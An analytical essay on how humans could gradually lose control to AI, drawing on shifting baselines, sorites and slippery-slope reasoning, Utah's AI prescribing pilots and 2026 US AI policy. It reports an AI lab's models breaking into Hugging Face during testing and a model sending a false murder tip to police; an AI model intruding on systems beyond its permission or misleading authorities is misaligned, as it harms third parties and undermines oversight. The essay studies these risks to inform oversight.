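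Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was little good evidence that a better keyboard existed. The same doubt applies to AI, since a hospital may keep using an AI system simply because it works. The hospital is locked in only if it would have been better off with another choice and would now find it too hard to change. That could happen if the system got worse after staff had lost the skills needed to replace it, and the Polish colonoscopy study suggests they might lose them.

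Suppliers can become dependent too. On 8 October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $50 billion, while investors had been assuming about $70 billion. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that shares in the computing company CoreWeave fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 6%. The timing doesn't prove that the news caused the fall, and the gap between the revenue figures came largely from differences in how companies count revenue. But if investors in chip and cloud companies react like this to a lower revenue estimate, those companies would have good reason to oppose a long pause.

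A pause in training could even increase dependence on AI. A lab that must keep paying for its chips but can't use them to train a new model has a strong reason to sell more use of its existing models. Its customers would then hand over more of their work during the pause and find it harder to stop afterwards.

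## Whether people would notice a gradual loss

A hospital that comes to depend on an AI system over ten years could still reverse this if somebody noticed in the sixth year. The drift view assumes that people mostly wouldn't notice, or wouldn't notice clearly enough to act. Christiano expected many people to sense vaguely that something was wrong, while Davidson couldn't see how the people running governments and AI companies would lose power without realizing it. Neither had data, and the nearest evidence comes from polls about AI and from people's reactions to other slow changes, mostly in nature.

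### Shifting baselines

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly wrote that each generation of biologists in his field took the fish stocks it first knew as normal and measured later losses against them. The next generation started from the depleted stocks, so it left the earlier losses out of its comparison. Pauly called this a shifting baseline, in which slow change goes unnoticed because what people take as normal changes too.

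Researchers later tested the idea by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. Compared with young fishers, old ones named five times as many species that had once been abundant and were now depleted, and four times as many fishing sites. On their best day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young ones had on theirs. Few young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common, although many people still remembered when they were.

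The catch figures probably overstate the difference, because older fishers have had more chances to make a record catch, and people tend to exaggerate their catches as they retell the story. The fishers' beliefs about the past matter more here, and *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* supports the survey's findings on them. In its interviews, older fishers again reported larger declines since 1970 than younger ones did.

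For AI, a generation in this sense could be very short. A programmer hired in 2026 may never have worked without AI, and if a company replaces most of its staff every few years, within a decade it could have few people left who remember how it worked without AI.

### Creeping normality

In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, the geographer Jared Diamond describes "creeping normalcy", in which larger ups and downs conceal a slow trend, so people can miss a change that happens within their own memory. One summer may be three degrees warmer than the last and the next four degrees cooler, so it takes a long time to see that summers are getting warmer. On average, each year is only slightly worse than the year before, and people's standard for a normal year slips too.

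Suppose a hospital tests every year how well its staff can work without AI. The score falls by 1 point a year on average, but luck typically moves it up or down by about 5 points. A manager who compared each score with the previous one would see a fall only 56% of the time. Fitting a line through all the scores would eventually reveal the decline, but it would take about eleven annual tests for the slope to reach twice its standard error, a common rough test for telling a trend from luck.

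Archaeologists and historians have challenged Diamond's accounts of how particular societies collapsed, but a small trend in noisy data is hard to see whether or not those accounts are right.

Writers on this subject nearly always mention the frog that sits in slowly heated water until it boils, but modern biologists reject the story. When water warms by about a degree a minute, a frog becomes more and more active and eventually jumps out if it can. A few nineteenth-century experiments with much slower heating seemed to confirm the story.

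### How fast people stop remarking on change

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how quickly Americans stop commenting on unusual weather. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and used a word list to identify those about weather. For each county and week, they compared the number of weather posts with the temperature's difference from that county's 1981–1990 average for the same week. They also looked at the county's temperatures over the previous 15 years, and controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, season and the number of Twitter users.

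People posted more about weather that was unusual for the place and time of year. But after a county had been unusually cold at that time of year for more than five years in a row, people no longer posted more about the cold. They seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, and most of all against the weather two to four years earlier. Moore and colleagues then applied this moving baseline to climate simulations with high emissions. Temperatures rose far above the 1981–2010 average over the century but were only slightly above the moving baseline, and in 26% of years they were below it.

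People kept minding the extreme temperatures after they had stopped talking about them, though. The researchers also measured the mood of posts that didn't mention weather, and it was still worse during extreme weeks after five to ten years of exposure.

The posts cover less than three years, so the result comes from comparing counties with different histories rather than following the same people over time. It is less precise for heat than for cold. It also concerns average temperatures, and people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods and wildfires.

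If people judged the loss of human skill in the same way, they could overlook even a complete loss. Suppose the imaginary electricity grid whose controllers retire over twelve years starts with 60 controllers and loses 5 each year. A director thinks of the simple average of the numbers from two to eight years ago as normal.

| Year | Controllers left | What the director thinks of as normal | Apparent shortfall | Real loss since the start |
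|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 45 | 25 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 35 | 25 | 50 |
| 12 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 60 |

The shortfall feels no worse in year 12 than in year 8, when 20 people could still run the grid by hand. Checking the staff list would correct this mistake, so a moving baseline is dangerous mainly where people rely on impressions because nobody keeps a count.

A moving baseline hides a change only if the change is slow. METR estimates that the length of task AI can handle doubles about every 3.6 months, which would mean a roughly 100,000-fold increase if it held for five years. That would astonish someone whose idea of normal was five years out of date. So people could keep being surprised by what AI can do while failing to notice the slower decline in what they can do without it. People may also adjust faster to AI than to weather, because they encounter AI every day but the third week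 of January only once a year, though nobody seems to have measured this.

### The same trend as yes-or-no data

How people see a slow change also depends on how it is presented. In experiments published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, people took a climate trend more seriously when they saw it as a series of yes-or-no events. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' account, traces the idea to Princeton, New Jersey, where a student found that residents missed skating on a lake that hadn't frozen for several winters.

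The researchers showed more than 700 people either a fictional town's winter temperatures or whether its lake had frozen each year. The two sets of data had equally strong trends. People who saw the lake data thought climate change had affected the town more. They also thought the temperature had changed more, even though only the other group had seen temperatures. Real data from lakes produced similar results.

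In a further experiment with about 400 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to report a sudden shift, and they agreed more about when it had happened. The data contained a gradual trend, so the researchers call the shift an "illusion". They think it may explain why the lake data seemed more serious. The experiments don't show which group judged the change more accurately, since people who saw temperatures may have underestimated it or people who saw the lake data may have overestimated it.

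AI's share of a company's code can rise smoothly without alarming anyone. A record of whether staff could run the company for a day without AI would probably get more attention. But the warning could come too late, because a single company might pass the test every year until it failed for good, with no occasional failures beforehand. Results from a hundred companies would be more useful, because some would fail well before the rest.

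The illusion could also mislead people about how they lost control. After a long run of passes followed by failures, they might look for the decision that caused the change, even though their skills had been declining steadily throughout.

### Do people see AI changing?

People can fail to respond to a slow change because they don't notice it, because they notice it but no longer mind, or because they mind but can't do anything about it. Clearer charts would help only in the first case. Diamond suspects that societies most often fail by not trying to solve a problem they have already noticed.

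Most Americans can see that AI is changing. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share at 63%, based on a February survey. YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats (71%), Republicans (66%) and independents (59%) thought AI was advancing too quickly.

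Forecasters have had mixed success predicting how fast AI would advance. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for AI's 2025 score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast was about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

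Forecasts that underestimate AI progress hinder preparation, because a government that expects a problem in 2032 won't be ready for it in 2028. But they may help people notice change, because progress that is faster than expected surprises them. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll by Quinnipiac University, found that a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. This suggests that their idea of normal had not kept up with the technology.

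All of this concerns AI in general. A woman who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may have no way of knowing that her hospital could no longer run its pharmacy by hand, or that AI agents now review other agents' work at a frontier lab. Diamond gives the example of land that looks lush even though its soil has few nutrients left, because the nutrients are in the plants. In the same way, a company's output may look excellent while its staff lose the ability to produce it themselves.

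In the cases researchers have examined, people often failed to notice problems. The Claude users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated those conversations well, and Anthropic took more than two months to find the false murder tip that its model had sent to the police. General concern about AI is therefore weak evidence that people would recognize a specific loss of control, though it may make them more willing to look for one.

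### Do they stop minding?

Americans' concern about AI has not fallen as their use of it has grown, which suggests that familiarity has not made them relax about it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who used AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November, while the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. In surveys by Pew Research Center (2026), 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2025 and 52% were a year later, a difference small enough to be chance. Quinnipiac University reported that Americans' views of AI had become more negative while their use of it increased.

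So there is little sign so far that Americans have stopped minding, which counts against one version of the drift view. But a year is a short test, and pollsters ask people directly. Moore and colleagues found that discomfort with the weather lasted even after people had stopped mentioning it, and a poll might have missed that silence. To detect a similar silence about AI, researchers would have to count unprompted complaints. People may also relax about particular uses while staying worried overall, as experienced users of Claude Code seem to do when they let it act without approval. Organizations can similarly relax about warning signs, as NASA did with its seals.

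### Can they do anything about it?

The polls fit this last failure best. About eight in ten adults think the American government should make keeping AI under human control a priority, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Yet 67% disapprove of how President Trump is handling AI, and few think one main party would handle it better than the other. Ortutay and Sanders note that even leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown to let regulation catch up, and that Trump has resisted because he fears China would gain an advantage.

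Diamond suggests one reason a problem might continue even when most people can see it. A few people make large, certain and immediate profits from it, while everyone else suffers a small and uncertain loss. For example, a company that lets AI handle customer complaints saves money this year, but each customer loses too little influence over the company to make a campaign worthwhile.

Jobs are different, because one person can lose a great deal at once. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry about AI was job loss, including his own. Americans are about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. A campaign to save jobs might therefore slow delegation to AI more than a campaign about control would, even if its organizers never thought about loss of control.

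People can sometimes act, since OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back in 2026. The polls also don't measure how much people would give up to keep human control. Someone can tell a pollster that human control is extremely important without giving anything up, and the same person may let an AI system answer her email because it saves her an hour.

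## Whether small reasonable steps can add up to an unreasonable result

Letting an AI system answer one email or pay one refund is usually sensible. On the drift view, people could lose control of AI through a long series of such choices, each about as reasonable as the last. Some people find this hard to believe because they expect reasonable steps to lead to a reasonable result. Others believe it so readily that they object to the first step. Philosophers have long studied both reactions, mostly using examples unrelated to AI.

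### Heaps of sand

The oldest example is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, Eubulides usually gets the credit for first formulating it, in the 4th century BC. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. One grain of sand is not a heap.
2. If *n* grains are not a heap, then *n* + 1 grains are not a heap.
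3. Therefore, a million grains are not a heap.

Both premises look true, and the conclusion is false. The same argument works for delegation:

1. An AI system may safely decide one matter unchecked.
2. If it may safely decide *n* matters unchecked, it may safely decide *n* + 1.
3. Therefore, it may safely decide a million matters unchecked.

Sorites arguments come in pairs, as an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, because one can subtract as well as add. If an AI system can't safely make a million decisions unchecked, then it can't safely make 999,999, and so on down to one, which would rule out even a spam filter. Adding one decision at a time gives an argument of the same form with the opposite conclusion, so neither argument is a good reason to trust AI or to ban it.

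Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the second premise. Timothy Williamson thinks that one particular grain turns the sand into a heap but that nobody can know which. Kit Fine developed the view that there are many acceptable places to draw the line, and that a statement is true if it holds wherever we draw it. Wherever we draw the line, some grain makes the difference, so the second premise is false, even though no single grain makes the difference in every case. Others hold that truth comes in degrees, so each step is very nearly true, but the small errors add up over a million steps. Contextualists think the boundary moves with our attention, so it never seems to fall between the two piles we are comparing.

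On all of these theories, we can reject the conclusion without knowing where the line is. Nobody can name the second at which night becomes day, but midnight is still different from noon. Similarly, we can't dismiss a worry about handing everything to AI just because nobody can say which handover would be one too many.

Delegation also differs from a heap of sand because decisions, unlike grains, vary in importance. Delegating the choice of a font adds as much to *n* as delegating a missile launch. Sometimes delegation has an exact safe limit. The imaginary country had to be able to run 40% of its essential services by hand to recover from a war, though its government might not have known that figure.

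### The self-torturer

The sorites paradox rests on a false premise, but Warren Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, described a case in which every step may really be worth taking. A man is attached to a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, each of which passes slightly more electric current through his body than the one below. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the highest ones are agony. Once a week he may try out the settings, then either stay where he is or accept $10,000 to move up by one. He can never permanently return to a lower setting.

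Each week, moving up one setting seems right to the self-torturer, since he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. But at setting 1,000, he would gladly return all $10 million to be back at 0. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes Quinn's remark that "most of us are like him in one way or another."

Quinn's solution is for the man to pick a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it. But if he planned to stop at 200, when he gets there he can still get $10,000 for moving to 201, a change he can't feel. Under the usual theory of rational choice, he can't turn down something he prefers, all things considered. One approach White (2015) considers in *The Problem of Self-Torture* is to ask when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. The man could say that he should change his plan only if he learns something new. At 200 he learns nothing that he didn't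 expect when he made the plan, so by this rule he should stop.

Other philosophers deny that every step is worth taking. Pain that rises from nothing to agony over 1,000 steps has to rise somewhere, even if the man can't feel it from one step to the next. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that living permanently at setting *n* is as bad for him as losing 20*n*² dollars. His overall gain is then 10,000*n* − 20*n*², which is highest at setting 250, where he is $1.25 million better off. The next step earns him $10,000 but adds pain as bad as losing $10,020. Every step after 250 is a mistake, though a very small one, and he breaks even at 500 and is $10 million worse off at 1,000. Much as Quinn concluded, he can't rely on comparing one setting with the next, so he has to choose a stopping point by comparing settings that are far apart.

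A shop that lets AI pay refunds of up to $200 faces a similar problem when somebody proposes raising the limit to $205. The increase seems harmless because it is so small, but a later increase to $210 would seem just as harmless. Evidence that the system now makes fewer mistakes would be a much better reason to raise the limit. Quinn's device never improves, whereas AI does, so a permanent limit could become wasteful or even lead to deaths. The self-torturer also makes all his choices himself, whereas nobody can choose a stopping point for all the competing firms that delegate to AI.

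### When a slippery-slope argument is good

Someone who objects to the first step because of where it may lead is making a slippery-slope argument. These arguments have a bad reputation, partly because people confuse them with the sorites paradox. In *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Eugene Volokh explains that such an argument is psychological, not logical. The claim is that people who accept the first step, A, will in practice be more likely to accept the bad result, B, even though they can clearly tell the two apart.

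Whether this is a good reason to refuse A depends on how much A raises the chance of B, how bad B would be, and how useful A is. If the benefit of A is 10 and the harm from B would be 100, we should refuse A when it raises the chance of B by more than ten percentage points, and otherwise accept it.

People easily overestimate that chance when the slope has many steps. If there are ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the end is 0.9^10, or about 35%. But the steps may not be independent. If the first has a 90% chance and each one makes the next a percentage point more likely, so that the tenth has a 99% chance, the total rises to about 57%. If people instead grow warier, so that each step makes the next a point less likely, the total falls to about 21%. We should also subtract the chance that B would have happened without A.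 If that was 30%, a 35% chance of B after A means that A adds only five points.

So a good slippery-slope argument needs a reason why A would make B more likely. Volokh (2003) lists several such reasons in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*. His standard example, which also appears in *Slippery Slope June*, is that gun registration might lead to confiscation. Registration makes confiscation easier because the police would already know who owned guns.

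Suppose a hospital lets AI renew prescriptions, and somebody objects that the AI will end up writing new ones with no doctor involved. Once the hospital has paid to connect the system to its patient records, new prescriptions cost little extra. People may also assume that the thinking behind the existing rule is sound because the rule exists, a habit Volokh calls the is-ought heuristic in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*. Volokh points out in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* that a halfway position can be expensive to run, and a hospital that pays doctors to check every renewal may tire of the expense. The first step can also shift political power, for instance if the company that sells the system uses its new income to lobby for looser rules.

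Another of Volokh's mechanisms depends on people who dislike the middle position more than either extreme. In a made-up example, a hospital board has nine members, in three groups of three:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | No AI | AI alone | AI with doctors checking |
| Managers | AI alone | AI with doctors checking | No AI |
| Patients' representatives | AI with doctors checking | No AI | AI alone |

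The doctors don't want AI to prescribe, but if it does, they would rather not spend their days checking it. The board first votes 6–3 to bring in AI with checks, with only the doctors against. A year later it votes 6–3 to drop the checks, with only the patients' representatives against. A proposal to go straight from no AI to AI alone would have lost 6–3. Everybody voted for what they preferred each time, but the board still ended up with an option that most of its members had considered worse than no AI. They could vote to go back, but only if the hospital still employed enough doctors.

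If the patients' representatives had foreseen the second vote, they would have opposed the first, and the hospital would never have tried AI with checks. In *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage*, Volokh describes this drawback of slippery slopes, that people reject a good first step because they fear the next one. The board could avoid this by deciding at the outset that dropping the checks requires seven votes. In *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, Volokh sees constitutions as tools of this kind.

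Psychologists have found some support for the idea that one step changes how people see the next. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, ran three experiments on how people redraw the boundaries of a category. The more alike the start and end of a slope were, the more likely people were to put both in the same category. For example, if a committee agrees that acne cream is routine enough for AI to prescribe, acne tablets may start to look routine too. Anderson et al. (2025), in *And the next thing you know*, summarize the same research as showing that people find a slippery-slope argument more convincing when the steps seem likely and the two ends seem similar. They also cite evidence that it matters who makes the argument. This suggests that people don't accept slippery-slope arguments blindly, but experiments on how people classify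 things can't show how often one step by a government actually leads to the next.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah gives a real example of a slope with steps marked out in advance. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot in which an AI system diagnoses mild to moderate acne and prescribes creams and gels for it. The state relaxes doctors' review in three stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out:

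| Stage | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1, for at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two doctors must approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, for at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a person |

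To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval.

This line is clear because everyone can count to it, even though nothing medically important separates the 100th patient from the 101st. The pilot also avoids the self-torturer's mistake, since the company can't move on merely because the next stage is only a little looser than this one. Unlike the self-torturer's steps, the pilot's steps can be reversed. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule", and a severe adverse event sends every prescription back to full review by doctors.

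It is harder to tell whether the evidence justifies each step. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in a thousand, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no such harm in 100 patients and a 61% chance of seeing none in 500, so even 500 patients are too few to rule out rare harms. That uncertainty is probably acceptable for acne cream, and Nolla's chief medical adviser said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. The same uncertainty would be much less acceptable for heart drugs, and the office is less willing to test uses where a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo.

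The line looks likely to hold within the pilot, because the state can end the agreement at any time. It is less secure from one pilot to the next. Utah's first prescribing pilot was with the company Doctronic. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allowed AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician had already written, but not to issue new ones. Nolan (2026) reported for *Fortune* in January that Doctronic's founders already hoped to add new prescriptions in low-risk cases. By October, another company had permission to issue them. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that this company's pilot was one of three new ones that could eventually provide care or medication without human review. Nolla's adviser hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and sees promise in treating urinary infections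 and flu.

The required level of agreement has not clearly risen with the risk either. A pilot for renewing psychiatric drugs must reach 98% over its first 250 requests and 99% over the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Nolla needs only 95%, even though its AI makes the diagnosis. The lower figure may be reasonable, since psychiatric drugs are more dangerous than acne cream, but it makes it harder to tell whether the state is adjusting its standards to the risk or relaxing them.

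Utah has also tightened some of its rules. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in April the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The pilot continued, but the state removed two drugs from it and changed the rule for reducing review, which had required 250 prescriptions in total and now requires 250 within each group of drugs. So Utah has moved quickly from renewals to new prescriptions, but under the watch of people who can push back. It is also not obvious that these steps lead to a bad result. If AI treats acne as well as doctors do, expanding to other mild conditions may be progress.

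### Governing society and completing a task

In November 2026, AI leaders argued explicitly about a slippery slope. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a common view inside Anthropic was that people should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Critics said this would lead to people forfeiting their free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

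Supporters of handing some decisions to AI argue, for example, that once figures show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less or not at all. This is a good argument about cars, but one can repeat it for every job that AI comes to do better. Even if each handover were an improvement, all of them together could leave nobody able to take the jobs back.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said greater automation of tasks could save lives, but might need to slow or stop where it caused severe job losses or let AI build its successors without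 enough human supervision.

His distinction is clear at the extremes, since driving a car is a task and passing laws is governing, but a good deal of governing consists of tasks. An AI system that chooses which tax returns to audit, which patients get a hospital bed first and which prisoners to release early would complete three tasks, and would also exercise a good deal of the state's power. Some of Amodei's own earlier remarks fall between the two categories. Mills notes that Amodei's 2024 essay imagined one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his previous remarks.

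The distinction is still useful even though some cases fall between its two sides. It also has a good justification in Amodei's argument that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. This argument doesn't weaken as AI gets better at the work, whereas a limit based only on AI's mistakes would disappear once AI stopped making them. But the argument protects people's formal authority better than their understanding. Ministers could keep signing every order after they could no longer follow the advice behind it. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years people will "just have no idea what is happening anymore."

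Amodei's line is much less likely to hold than Utah's, since no agreement says which tasks count as governing, and no official can return those tasks to people. Lovely (2026) goes further in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, arguing that replacing people with machines is itself incompatible with democratic control because nobody voted for it. This is a fair complaint about who is drawing the line now, but it goes too far as an objection to the line itself, because nobody voted for most earlier technologies either, and voters can still regulate them.

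The limit on AI building its successors will probably come under pressure first. The Straits Times reports that Claude already wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September and was speeding up work on the next model. Amodei wants meaningful human supervision to continue, but supervision can shrink gradually while everyone still calls it meaningful. He also wants the law to make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. That rule would be easier to defend because, although the length of the wait is as arbitrary as Utah's 100 patients, anyone with access to a lab's records could check whether the lab had waited.

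## Whether AI policy moves in small steps or in bursts

The waiting period that Amodei proposes would need a law, as would most limits on what a lab may hand over to AI. Political scientists have two main accounts of how governments change policy. In one, officials adjust it a little at a time, and in the other, it hardly changes for years and then shifts suddenly. The success of a plan that relies on a government stepping in at the right moment depends a good deal on which account is more accurate.

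### The case for muddling through

In *The science of "muddling" through*, Lindblom (1959) described two ways an official might deal with inflation. The official could rank every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, then compare every possible policy, including the abolition of prices. Or he could aim mainly to keep prices level, compare the few policies that come to mind, and expect to try again when the results disappoint him.

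The second method, which Lindblom called successive limited comparisons, is the basis of incrementalism. Officials consider only options that differ slightly from what they already do. Lindblom argued that nobody can carry out the first method on a hard problem, because it takes more information than anyone has and people don't agree on how to rank values. They can still often agree on the next step. Two senators may both vote to extend a pension scheme, one to help the poor and the other to please employers.

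He also thought small steps were wise. An official who makes a small change can predict the result from experience, and can undo a mistake before it does much harm. *Assessing incrementalism* describes another part of his argument, that every important interest has a watchdog, so if one agency overlooks an interest, another will defend it. He admitted that officials could miss an excellent policy only because it was too different from the present one.

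The argument for small steps is a good one for most policies, but it is weaker for loss of control. Small steps are safe only while people can still correct their mistakes, and losing control of AI might be a mistake they can't correct. Working in small steps also takes time. At the pace of progress METR estimates, an official who revises a rule once a year would face systems that can handle tasks about ten times as long as at the previous revision. It is also unclear who the watchdog would be, since few agencies are responsible for making sure that people can still manage without AI.

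### Long calm and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave the rival account, punctuated equilibrium, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), arguing that policy stays nearly still for long periods and then changes in bursts. Presidents and legislators can attend to only a few issues at once, so they leave the rest to small communities of officials, companies and experts. Each community protects its policy partly by maintaining a favourable image of it.

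American nuclear power had such a community after the Second World War, when most people saw it as cheap, modern energy. Critics gradually reframed it as a danger to health and the environment, which gave courts, state governments and other congressional committees a reason to get involved. This change came before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Press coverage had turned hostile years earlier, and utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by the time of the accident.

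In this theory, friction causes both the calm and the bursts. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) compares policy to the plates of the earth's crust, which friction holds in place until the pressure is large enough to move them with a jolt. Its example is Social Security, the American public pension. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both urged Congress to expand it in the 1940s, but Congress made only two minor changes. Then in 1950 it raised benefits by 77% and greatly increased the number of people covered.

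### What the budgets show

If officials made many small, independent adjustments, yearly changes in spending would roughly follow a bell curve. Jones and colleagues tested this on American budgets from 1947 to 2000, adjusted for inflation. Most changes were tiny, so the distribution had a tall, thin peak. But it also had far more huge changes than a bell curve would predict, and these accounted for most of the total change.

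Kurtosis measures how much of the variation in a set of figures comes from rare extreme values, and it equals 3 for a bell curve. If a department's budget changed by 1% in 98 years out of 100 and by 30% in the other two, with increases as common as cuts, the kurtosis of those changes would be about 45.

| What changes | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| A bell curve, for comparison | 3 |
| Votes in House of Representatives elections | 3.7 |
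| Number of presidential executive orders on a topic | 9.8 |
| Number of *New York Times* stories on a topic | 10.2 |
| Number of laws on a topic | 23.8 |
| Number of House hearings on a topic | 29.3 |
| Money Congress authorizes for a budget category | 85.3 |

The figures mostly rise with the number of people who have to agree. Hearings are an exception, since a committee can hold one far more easily than Congress can pass a law. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found the same general pattern in the United States, Belgium and Denmark, with friction increasing at later stages of policy-making.

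This is strong evidence against pure incrementalism, at least for budgets, but weaker evidence that friction is the reason. PoliSciData's *Heavy-Tailed Policy Changes* summarizes one objection, that the pressures on a government may vary more in some periods than in others. Suppose these pressures have a standard deviation of 1 in nine years out of ten and 5 in the tenth. If a government responded in exact proportion, its policy changes would have a kurtosis of about 16 without any friction. Kurtosis is also very sensitive to a few extreme values, which is why Jones and colleagues left out changes of more than 1,000%.

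The theory is also much better at explaining a burst afterwards than at predicting one. Jones and his co-authors accept that this is true of earthquakes and expect similar trouble with policy. Members of Congress introduced 54 Social Security bills in 1941 and 17 in 1943, and nobody would have had reason to expect a reform in 1950 from either number.

### From the Hugging Face intrusion to the Accord

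In 2026 American AI policy had many shocks to respond to. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion on its own and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own testing, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

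A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. "Pacing the Frontier" asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It didn't ask any company to slow down at that point. Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording.

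On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump described it as "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). The commitments had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

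| Date in 2026 | Event | Binding on the labs? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs an order for government review of new frontier models | No |
| June and July | Anthropic suspends two models for several weeks to comply with export controls | Yes |
| 28 July | Lab employees publish their petition | No |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the Accord | No |
| 15 October | The task force adopts its charter and starts a 120-day study period | No |
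| 3 December | The companies accept deadlines under the Accord | No |

Attention came in a burst. The Accord came ten weeks after the disclosure, although the timing doesn't prove that the breach caused it. Axios dates the administration's role as a gatekeeper from April, when Anthropic revealed what its Mythos model could do to software security. That fits the idea of reframing quite well, because an issue the administration had treated mainly as a race with China became partly a matter of domestic security.

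The policies themselves look more like Lindblom's small steps. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) points out that the Biden White House had also obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies to test their models, in 2023. Adding outside auditors, with a deadline for hiring them, is a modest step beyond that. Anybody can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight.

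A May draft of the June order proposed a review of 90 days before release, but the signed version allows up to 30, according to PPC Land (2026). Trump had cancelled the first signing because, as Fortune (2026) quotes him, he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. A coalition letter from the advocacy group ARI (2026) called for the release of the voluntary review's details in September, but they were still secret in October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

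The government's strongest action of the period used a power it already had. Export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use for weeks, and officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Both happened before the petition. Congress passed nothing comparable. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that on the day of the Accord, the Speaker of the House promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

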